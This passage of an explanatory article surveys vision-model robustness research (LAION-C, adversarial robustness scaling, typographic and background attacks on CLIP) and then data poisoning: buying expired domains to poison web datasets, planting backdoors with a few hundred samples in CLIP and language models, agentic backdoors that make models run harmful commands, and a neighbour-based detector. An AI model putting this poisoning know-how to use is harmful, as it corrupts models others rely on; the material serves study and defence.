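where μ is the average embedding of a collection, Σ its covariance matrix (which records the spread) and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Two collections with the same average and spread have a distance of 0. Using a CLIP model for the embeddings, Li and colleagues measured about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

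The FID compares whole collections of images, so it can't rule out that LAION contains some pictures like those in LAION-C. Glitch effects are a plausible example, since the code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion was inspired by a public program that makes them. There is good evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to models trained on LAION than ImageNet-C's are, but it is an assumption that the models have never seen them.

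### What the models scored

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. On ImageNet-C, average accuracy stayed close to or above 60% and dropped little as the corruptions got stronger, but on LAION-C it fell steeply. The best model, the very large EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all distortions and strengths, compared with 19.9% for ResNet-50.

Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict accuracy on LAION-C. Three of the models score 87.4%, 87.6% and 88.3% on undamaged ImageNet photographs, but 47.7%, 42.3% and 57.8% on LAION-C. The first, a BEiT model, gets 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, not far above guessing, while the last, a CLIP model, gets 55.4%. Among general-purpose models, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on a sample of 48,000 pictures. Both are several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

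ImageNet-C is still useful for comparing models. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the tests put about 83% of all pairs of models in the same order. ImageNet-C is more misleading about how far accuracy can fall.

A low score could also mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic. So most of the pictures can be classified, at least by a model trained on these distortions.

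The evidence is less solid for Stickers than for Vertical Lines. The paper also reports accuracy at each strength, and for Stickers those results average 45.4% before the extra training and 61.0% after it, which doesn't match the headline figures. The Geometric Shapes figures have the same problem. At the hardest Stickers level, the model was only 14.3% accurate after the extra training, so many of those pictures may be impossible to classify. For Vertical Lines, the two sets of figures agree, and the model was still 90.0% accurate at the hardest level after the extra training.

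In the same check, training on the distortions raised accuracy on Vertical Lines by about 42 points and left accuracy on undamaged photographs almost unchanged (99.8% before, 99.2% after). If web data give a model even part of that exposure to blur and noise, its ImageNet-C score will be much higher than its score on distortions it has not seen.

### Nineteen people and the best model

To measure how hard the pictures are for people, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a laboratory. Each student saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and had 2 seconds after each one to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a small bonus for good results. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths.

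| Distortion | Best model overall (EVA-G) | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The best people did better than the model on the three distortions that scramble the whole picture, but the model did far better on the two that cover parts of the picture and on the checkerboard. Li and colleagues call this a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people.

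The comparison between people and models has weak points. Each person worked through two sets of five blocks with one distortion per set, so nobody saw all six, and the "best person" must be a composite of different people. Only about six people saw each distortion, whereas the best model is the best of 58. People also had only a few seconds per picture and might have done better with more time. These problems would not explain a gap of 40 points on Geometric Shapes, but they matter for the distortions where people and models score about the same.

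Equal accuracy doesn't mean that models and people fail on the same pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*, which asks how often two observers are both right or both wrong, compared with what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pictures on which they agree in this sense, and pₑ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. The paper reports low values for models and people, giving the range as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another.

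Suppose a person and a model each get 60% of the pictures right and κ is 0.3. They would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the pictures, and they actually agree on 52% + 0.3 × 48%, or about 66%. In every 100 pictures, there are about 17 that only the person gets right and another 17 that only the model gets right. A tester who compares only the two averages will see no difference and miss the 17 failures that the person avoided.

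*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) puts confidence intervals around published error consistency values. It reports that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to distinguish reliably between models. The LAION-C experiment collected only one human answer per picture, so its data can't be used to estimate how consistent two people would be with each other.

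Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background when the object is hidden. On the strongest Stickers pictures, where almost none of the object is visible, certain models still do better than people. A model that answers "boat" because the picture contains some water will do well on this test but may fail on a boat parked in a driveway. If they are right, part of the models' lead on the covered pictures comes from guessing based on the surroundings, which is useful but isn't the robustness the test was meant to measure.

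### How much does overlap explain?

The case for LAION-C rests on the idea that web-trained models do well on older tests because they have seen similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing such pictures from the training data and training CLIP again. Before the removal, LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate.

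For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every picture in their LAION subset that was more similar to the test picture, so the remaining web data were no closer to the test than ImageNet is. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R. CLIP's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches, so copies and near-copies could explain only a small part of CLIP's lead.

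But the 2023 study deleted only pictures very similar to those in the test. If the test contained a drawing of a beagle, the study removed similar drawings of beagles and left millions of drawings of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen without any drawings. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of those labels, and used it to extract 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They found that at least 6.4% of the pictures in the 2023 study's cleaned dataset were still renditions.

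They then trained one CLIP model on the 57 million natural pictures and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. They tested both on seven sets of renditions from which they had removed stray photographs. The model trained on the random sample reached 39.6% accuracy, and the model trained on natural pictures reached 17.8%. On natural test pictures, the model trained only on natural ones was slightly better (39.7% against 37.0%). The gap stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures.

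The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, such as collages, that the natural set lacked, and these might have made the difference. To rule this out, the team replaced 13 million of the natural pictures with the same number of renditions. Accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, and accuracy on natural pictures hardly changed. The team concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of handling unfamiliar kinds of picture, and says this directly challenges its 2023 result.

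The two results are consistent if CLIP needs to have seen many pictures in a style, such as drawings, but not the test pictures themselves. However, both experiments deal with style, and neither removed blurred or compressed pictures. The claim that ImageNet-C has lost its value because of exposure therefore rests on less direct evidence from the search of LAION, the models trained on generated pictures and the large effect of practice on LAION-C. Retraining CLIP without damaged pictures would be a better test, but it would require a classifier that can reliably recognise damage, and Li and colleagues describe the boundaries of such distortions as fuzzy.

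CLIP's training data included cartoons. This isn't a problem for a company that sorts scanned cartoons, because a test on cartoons measures the performance it needs to know about. But it matters when someone uses the cartoon score as evidence of how CLIP handles kinds of pictures that were not in the training data.

### Do artificial distortions resemble real failures?

LAION-C's Mosaic distortion rebuilds an image out of other photographs, which no camera does. A model might fail on LAION-C because of a weakness that never matters in use, or pass and still fail on some ordinary change that the test leaves out. Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial, but defend them as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general, since any realistic damage is probably on the web already. Each distortion also targets a particular ability. Mosaic, for example, requires the model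 to judge the picture as a whole and ignore misleading details.

There is decent evidence of this kind for ordinary corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) studies models trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every part of a street scene. Their average results on the ImageNet-C corruptions correlated very strongly with their results on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad conditions. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' finding on blurry photographs, but it is not evidence about mosaics or stickers. Testers face an awkward choice, because the corruptions known to resemble real damage are also the ones that web-trained models have most likely seen.

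Testers can also choose corruptions to suit the field where a model will be used. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which GPT-4o reads a description of the field and picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list, with a majority vote over several runs. Its choices were consistent from run to run. A hospital and a car maker would get different tests, which should be closer to what their models will face. But the list contains only known corruptions, and web data may already include many of them.

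Researchers could measure whether LAION-C predicts real failures. Using Taori and colleagues' method, they could take many models, remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, and check whether those that do better than expected on LAION-C also do better than expected on photographs with a real and recent change, such as a new type of sensor. Li and colleagues base their recommendation on how they built the test, not on such a comparison. The test will also become less useful as models train on its images. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but the images are public, and software that collects billions of files from the web will not automatically exclude them.

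## Thirty-six image models compared by training data

A model trained on more images should be harder to fool, because it sees more kinds of lighting, damage and style. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, measures this effect across 36 image classifiers, with training sets ranging from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs to 22 billion images from the web. Twelve are CLIP models. Others learned from hand-labelled photographs, and four belong to DINOv2, a family from Meta that learns from pictures without labels or captions.

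### Six families of alterations

The team altered the pictures in ways meant to leave the object recognisable, and set no limit on how far pixel values could move.

- *Random perturbations* change the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount.
- *Circle masks* lay a pattern of circles over the whole picture at one of four opacities, an idea from online CAPTCHA puzzles.
- *Polygon masks* do the same with rows of nested polygons, in seven versions.
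- *Background swaps* cut the object out and paste it onto plain black or one of two noise patterns.
- *Corruptions* come from ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues describe such damage as typically absent from standard training sets, but Li and colleagues easily found similar pictures in LAION.
- *Renditions* are the paintings, toys and embroideries of ImageNet-R.

The team's attack success rate is the share of photographs a model got right before the alteration that it got wrong afterward. For the corruptions and renditions, the team estimated this rate from overall accuracy before and after. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 photographs right before and 600 after, the estimate is 25%. But if the model got 230 of those 800 wrong afterward and 30 of the other 200 right, the true rate is about 29%. Where the team could calculate both figures, the estimate was 3.1 percentage points too low on average.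 A model's overall score is the average of its rates for the six families.

A circle mask at a given opacity is the same for every photograph and classifier, and the colour shifts are random, so these alterations are not optimised against a particular model.

An attacker can succeed much more often by trying all 11 masks on a model and keeping the most effective one. The success rate against DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models, rises from its overall average of 10.3% to 26.6%, and the rate against OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 rises from 26.5% to 78.2%. The most effective mask was usually the same throughout a model family, so the attacker wouldn't need to know exactly which model a company uses.

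### Why the data effect nearly vanishes

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted one line to the scores against the number of training images, n, and another to the scores against the number of parameters, p:

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(n)

ASR = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(p)

ASR is the attack success rate in percent. Ten times more data goes with about 3.2 points fewer successes, and ten times more parameters with about 13.4 points fewer. But developers usually train large models on large datasets (the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59), so each line takes credit for some of the other's effect. The team therefore fitted both at once:

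ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(n) − 12.53 log₁₀(p)

In the joint formula, the effect of model size hardly changes, but the effect of data almost disappears. Among these 36 models, a dataset ten times larger comes with a model about 1.64 times larger. That extra size accounts for about 2.7 points, and the data itself accounts for 0.46, which together give the original 3.2.

The DINOv2 results support the figure for model size. The four models all learned from the same 142 million images, and their average failure rate falls from 32.6% for the smallest (23 million parameters) to 10.3% for the largest (1.14 billion), or about 13 points for each tenfold increase in size.

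The figure for data is probably too low. Two CLIP models use the same ViT-L/14 design and the same data selection method, MetaCLIP. The one trained on 400 million pairs failed 27.1% of the time, and the one trained on 2.5 billion failed 24.3%. For a smaller design trained on LAION, going from about 400 million to 2 billion pairs cut the failure rate from 41.9% to 40.2%. These comparisons suggest that the failure rate falls by 2.5 to 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. The joint formula may underestimate this effect because the largest datasets are also the least carefully selected.

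There are also large exceptions to both laws. PaliGemma, a Google model that combines vision and language, is the largest of the 36 at 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion images. The formula for model size predicts a failure rate of about 14%, but the measured rate is 32%. The laws have no error bars, and they describe models that companies happened to build, not an experiment that varied one thing at a time.

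### Web-crawled data against other data

In an appendix, the team fitted separate lines for models trained on web-crawled datasets and for the rest:

web-crawled: ASR = 69.96 − 4.40 log₁₀(n)

other: ASR = 63.16 − 4.38 log₁₀(n)

The slopes are nearly identical. At a billion images (log₁₀(n) = 9), the lines give about 30% for web-crawled data and 24% for other data.

The grouping behind these lines is odd. Refitting the lines to the per-model results in the appendix reproduces both almost exactly if the web-crawled group contains only the 12 CLIP models and PaliGemma. The other group then includes four SigLIP models, although they resemble CLIP and were trained on 22 billion images from WebLI, a Google dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, Zimmerli and colleagues describe the two largest SigLIP models as trained at web scale.

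Moving the SigLIP models to the web-crawled group leaves that group's rate at a billion images near 30%. The other group's line becomes much steeper, falling by almost 12 points per tenfold increase in images, to about 8% at a billion. That 8% is an extrapolation, because the largest dataset left in the group has 142 million images. Models trained on web-crawled data still do worse for a given number of images, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

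The same problem is far worse for the team's estimate of how much data would reduce the failure rate to zero. The lines reach zero at 7.65 quadrillion images for web-crawled data and 263 trillion for other data, and even the lower figure is about 12,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the study. A failure rate can't go below zero, as these lines eventually do, so the true curve has to flatten somewhere. The lines also ignore model size. At the joint formula's 0.46 points per tenfold increase in data, getting from 24% to zero would take 52 tenfold increases. The team reasonably uses the extrapolation to argue that scale alone won't close the gap, but the image counts mean very little.

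### DINOv2 and CLIP side by side

The best evidence that selection matters is the comparison of DINOv2 with models trained on far more data. Lower figures in this table are better. "ViT-B/32" is a smaller network with larger tiles.

| Model | Training images | Parameters | Average failure rate, six families | Failure rate on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1,140 million | 10.3% | 17.9% |
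| DINOv2-L | 142 million | 306 million | 12.6% | 19.4% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 1,136 million | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| CLIP EVA02-L | 2 billion | 428 million | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 5 billion | 986 million | 22.8% | 6.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 428 million | 26.5% | 11.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 2 billion | 151 million | 40.2% | 19.5% |

DINOv2-L does better than every CLIP model and has fewer parameters than most of them, so size doesn't explain the difference. But DINOv2 has an advantage in this test, because most of the altered pictures are ImageNet photographs and it needs a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels before it can classify anything. The CLIP models had no such training. The order reverses on renditions, as one would expect if web data contains many drawings and cartoons.

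A dataset can also be called curated without anyone having checked its images by hand. Most of DINOv2's 142 million images came from the web, and Meta's software picked them from a much larger pool because they resembled images in existing curated datasets.

Automatic selection can also leave gaps. One CLIP ViT-L/14 was trained on DFN-2B, two billion image-text pairs that Apple chose with a filtering network. Under the faintest circle mask, it failed on fewer photographs than the MetaCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs (15.0% compared with 23.2%), but under the strongest mask it failed on more (87.7% compared with 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have thrown out pictures of partly hidden objects, but they did not check the discarded pictures.

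### New shapes but not new colours

Testers often fix a failure by adding the inputs that caused it to the training data. To see how well this fix generalizes, the team fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-50, which had done badly on the masks, with polygon masks on half of the training photographs. The copies' accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

The repair also worked well on new shapes. With masks of 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, the original network failed on 38.7% and 46.8% of photographs, while all three retrained copies failed on less than 16%. Rotating the pattern or changing the number of nested polygons made little difference.

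New colours were harder. The copy trained with a single colour scheme failed more often on two others. All three copies got worse on a scheme that none had seen, though the drop was smaller for the two trained with two schemes. A tester who varied only the shapes would have wrongly concluded that the weakness was gone.

The team also showed one of the strongest polygon masks to six people, who sorted 25 pictures at each opacity into ten classes. At the highest opacity, people got 93.3% right, compared with 87.2% for the copy trained on one colour scheme, 69.1% for a CLIP model and 26.2% for the original ResNet-50. The copy had trained on this mask's colours but not its pattern. The masks leave most pictures readable to people, although 25 pictures is a small sample and nobody ran the same check on the circle masks.

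### Words written in the picture

CLIP can classify an object by the text on it, a weakness that none of the six families tests. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the brand on a bottle, so a model can match the image to its caption by reading those words. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, traces the discovery of this weakness to work from 2021 in which researchers stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label.

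In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, for example a clock next to the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each model chose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. For comparison, the team made versions with the writing covered in the colour of the note, and others with the same word typed in by computer.

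Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten notes cut accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, so it classified most of the photographs by the word instead of the object.

Comparing the typed versions with the handwritten photographs gives an estimate of how many real failures the typed versions catch. Handwriting fooled a typical CLIP-type model on about 359 photographs, and the typed version also fooled it on 341 of those, or 95%. For chat models that accept pictures, typed words caught only 201 of 325 failures, or 62%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer-made attacks are a reliable stand-in for real ones, which seems fair for CLIP but too generous for the chat models. The larger commercial chat models were hard to fool. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2, though both are now several generations old.

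Scores depended heavily on the choice of web data. The same ViT-B/16 design scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes after training on CommonPool, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web, and 71.2% after training on only the CommonPool pairs that OpenAI's CLIP model had rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passes on CLIP's weakness. This is plausible, because CLIP would give a high rating to a photograph of a word captioned with that word. LAION's builders used the same kind of filter, and the two models of this design trained on LAION data scored about 69%.

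Part of the difference may be because models trained on poor data read text badly. Models with smaller tiles, which can make out finer detail, also tended to be fooled more often. If better reading makes a model easier to fool, a training set that makes CLIP more capable could make this failure worse.

Testers can also look for such faults without altering pictures. *From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP models for components that push a picture towards a class more than expected, and people then inspect what those components respond to. This turned up more than 220 failure cases, including some involving written words and others involving ambiguous class names such as "crane", which could be a bird or a machine. Larger CLIP models did better on this test, whereas Westerhoff and colleagues found no link between model size and the damage done by sticky notes.

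### Unusual backgrounds

Captions also tie objects to their surroundings. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" show snow, a model can get many of them right by recognising snow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test for this, called CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected wildlife photographs from the site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and used the photographs to test a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. They kept 45 kinds of animal for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, and sorted the photographs into an easy and a hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

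The model's overall drop was 30 points, but that figure is weak evidence because the team used this model's mistakes to choose the photographs. Other CLIP models, which are better evidence, lost between 9 and 24 points. For the ViT-B/16 design, training on five times more LAION data reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while training on DataComp, a more heavily filtered web dataset, reduced it to 16.1. Yet the model of this design trained on DataComp did worst of ten on the sticky notes, with 68.4%, so data that helps with one fault doesn't necessarily help with another.

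Models trained only on ImageNet lost 8 to 20 points, and Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust to the backgrounds than CLIP is. The photographs were chosen from a CLIP model's mistakes, which biases the comparison against CLIP. A test built from an ImageNet model's mistakes might well show the opposite.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that the gap remains after replacing the background with grey and cropping the picture, so the animals in the hard group must differ in other ways. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measured which parts of a picture CLIP relies on by hiding groups of tiles and recording how far the match with the class name fell. On CounterAnimal, CLIP got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background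 caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, so backgrounds account for about a tenth of the gap. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

Agarwal and colleagues then used image-editing software to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, though it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Changing the background can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much. The edited pictures are also an imperfect test, because the software may have altered the objects too.

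### What black-box testing leaves out

All of these tests use pictures prepared without using the model's gradients. Optimised white-box attacks, which do use them, can lower accuracy much further. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked a higher-resolution version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, the usual limit for ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0%. The ordinary version failed on only about a quarter of the pictures in the six-family average, so black-box scores reveal very little about the worst case.

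Adversarial training helps, but it can take 5 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, so most researchers train a finished CLIP model a little further on attacked ImageNet photographs, as in TeCoA and FARE. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start, using about a billion web images from DataComp. In the table, ImageNet-A is a set of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because an ordinary network got them wrong.

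| Model | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, after the attack | ImageNet-A, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

ΔCLIP comes close to the RobustBench record of 62.12% for ImageNet, although the tests may differ in detail. It is also a larger network than the other three, so the training method may not fully explain its result. All three robust models trade accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A for their resistance, and the two that received only a little extra training lose the most.

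Training on pictures and captions from the web also seems to help on a small scale. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained CLIP model on attacked versions of one million LAION pictures with their captions. The resulting model did better across 14 other datasets than versions trained on ImageNet's class labels, and more web data improved it further.

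The strength of the attack still matters for these models. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), PGD at a budget of 4 steps left FARE with 11.49% accuracy and AutoAttack left it with 7.53%, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the model's robustness by about half. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence trained at a budget of 1 step and reports 68.93% accuracy on pictures of pets at 4 steps. The test used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and omitted Square Attack, so the result could reflect hidden gradients.

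Resistance to optimised attacks doesn't carry over to natural changes either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares ordinary CLIP with adversarially trained versions at classifying naturally difficult images, marking out objects in them and answering questions about them. The adversarially trained versions did worse in most cases.

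## A backdoor found in a web-scraped image dataset

The tests described so far alter the pictures given to a finished model. Someone who can alter the training data instead may be able to plant a backdoor, and a few hundred pictures among millions can be enough. In 2025, researchers ran their detector for planted backdoors on a popular web dataset that they had not tampered with and found what looks like a backdoor that nobody planted.

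### Pictures that change after a dataset is published

Most web image datasets are lists of links, so a picture can change when its domain gets a new owner. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and found that 1.04% of the pictures in CC3M and 0.71% of those in LAION-400M were on expired domains. Many of these domains were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.08% of CC3M or 0.05% of LAION-400M. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60.

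Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones contain some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. People also still download the pictures on old lists. The team bought six domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. In six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. CC3M, released in 2018, still had at least 29 a month.

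The new owner of a domain controls the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the list. To see how much this limits an attacker, the team took its own copy of LAION-400M and replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, whose captions already suited the attack. The attack aimed to make a CLIP model trained on the copy put one particular picture in a chosen wrong class, and it succeeded 60% of the time.

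Datasets made from snapshots have a different weakness, because a snapshot keeps false text even after the source is corrected. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, if nothing else had stopped the attacker.

They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, a sign that someone might have already bought them to poison the data. The only match was a domain in CC3M whose new owner was showing advertisements.

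The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, including CC3M, CC12M and four LAION lists, now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. The most popular download program can check these hashes and discard files that don't match. The team also told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested holding snapshots back for review. By the team's figures, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

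Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who keeps only matching pictures loses the other 1.8 million, most of which websites had probably just resized or recompressed. Hash checks also miss pictures that were a problem from the start, because a match shows only that a picture is the one the maintainers listed.

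### How few poisoned items are enough

Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP models on CC3M after tampering with 300 of its 3 million image-caption pairs. The trigger was a checkered patch covering less than 1% of a picture. When they added the patch to new photographs, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. With only three poisoned pairs, they made 40% of the models they trained misclassify one particular picture.

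The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the dataset. Using 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well whether the whole dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With only 75, the backdoor was just as strong in small datasets but became weaker once the dataset reached two or three million pairs.

Language models show a similar pattern on a larger scale. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. It worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and in none with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

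Backdoors that teach a model behaviours other than gibberish can take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that further trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mix of clean examples and poisoned ones meant to make it misuse its software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

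Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. They poisoned 0.1% of the web text used to train small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With a trigger that looks like ordinary text, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran a harmful command on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) on 13.1%. These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. A rarer kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even in the largest model.

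### Why ordinary scores stay the same

Experiments confirm that a backdoor does not show up on a clean test set, which contains no triggers. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned was significantly less accurate than a clean one. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the harmful command.

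The adversarial tests in earlier sections wouldn't help much either. An optimised attack that makes small changes to an image's pixels can reduce OpenAI's CLIP to 0% accuracy, and it would presumably do the same to a backdoored copy, so a tester couldn't tell the two apart by their scores. Corruption benchmarks and circle masks apply fixed lists of changes, which are unlikely to include an attacker's patch. Guessing the patch is hopeless because there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, ways to fill a 16-by-16-pixel square with black and white. Patterns close to the real one would probably also trigger the backdoor, but a tester has no reason to start near it.

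A tester therefore needs some way of searching for the backdoor itself, either in the training data or in the model.

### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, searched the data for backdoor samples. They assumed the defender controls training but doesn't know what the trigger looks like, which class the attacker chose, how many pairs are poisoned, or whether any are. Their method has four steps.

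1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted data in the usual way, which also teaches it the backdoor if there is one.
2. Use the model to turn every training picture into an embedding.
3. Compare each picture with a random batch of 2,048 pairs and give it a score for how isolated it is.
4. Discard the pairs with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

The method works because pictures with the same trigger share a strong feature, so CLIP's training moves their embeddings close together and far from those of ordinary pictures. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 of them on average. A poisoned picture is therefore the only one in its batch about 81% of the time, and all its neighbours are then ordinary pictures with distant embeddings.

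Distance alone can mislead, because some ordinary subjects are rare and their pictures are far apart too. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing a picture's isolation with that of its neighbours:

SLOFₖ(q) = (1/k) · Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o of q

Here q is the picture being scored, and k-dist is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. As a simpler example, suppose k = 2, a picture's k-dist is 0.9, and its two nearest neighbours have k-dists of 0.3 and 0.45. The ratios are 3 and 2, so the score is their average, 2.5. A picture in an evenly spread group scores about 1, whether the group is dense or sparse.

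The team also tested k-dist alone and DAO, a refinement of SLOF that raises each ratio to a power that depends on how the data spread out around that neighbour.

### What the detector caught

The researchers tested the detector on backdoors they had planted themselves. They trained CLIP models on CC3M with several kinds of trigger, nearly all meant to make the model answer "banana". They used two image encoders (the part of CLIP that processes pictures), a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16.

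The table gives detection as AUC, the probability that a random poisoned pair gets a higher SLOF score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show how often the attack worked on ResNet-50 models before and after the team removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained from scratch.

| Attack | Detection, ResNet-50 | Detection, ViT-B/16 | Attack success before filtering | Attack success after filtering |
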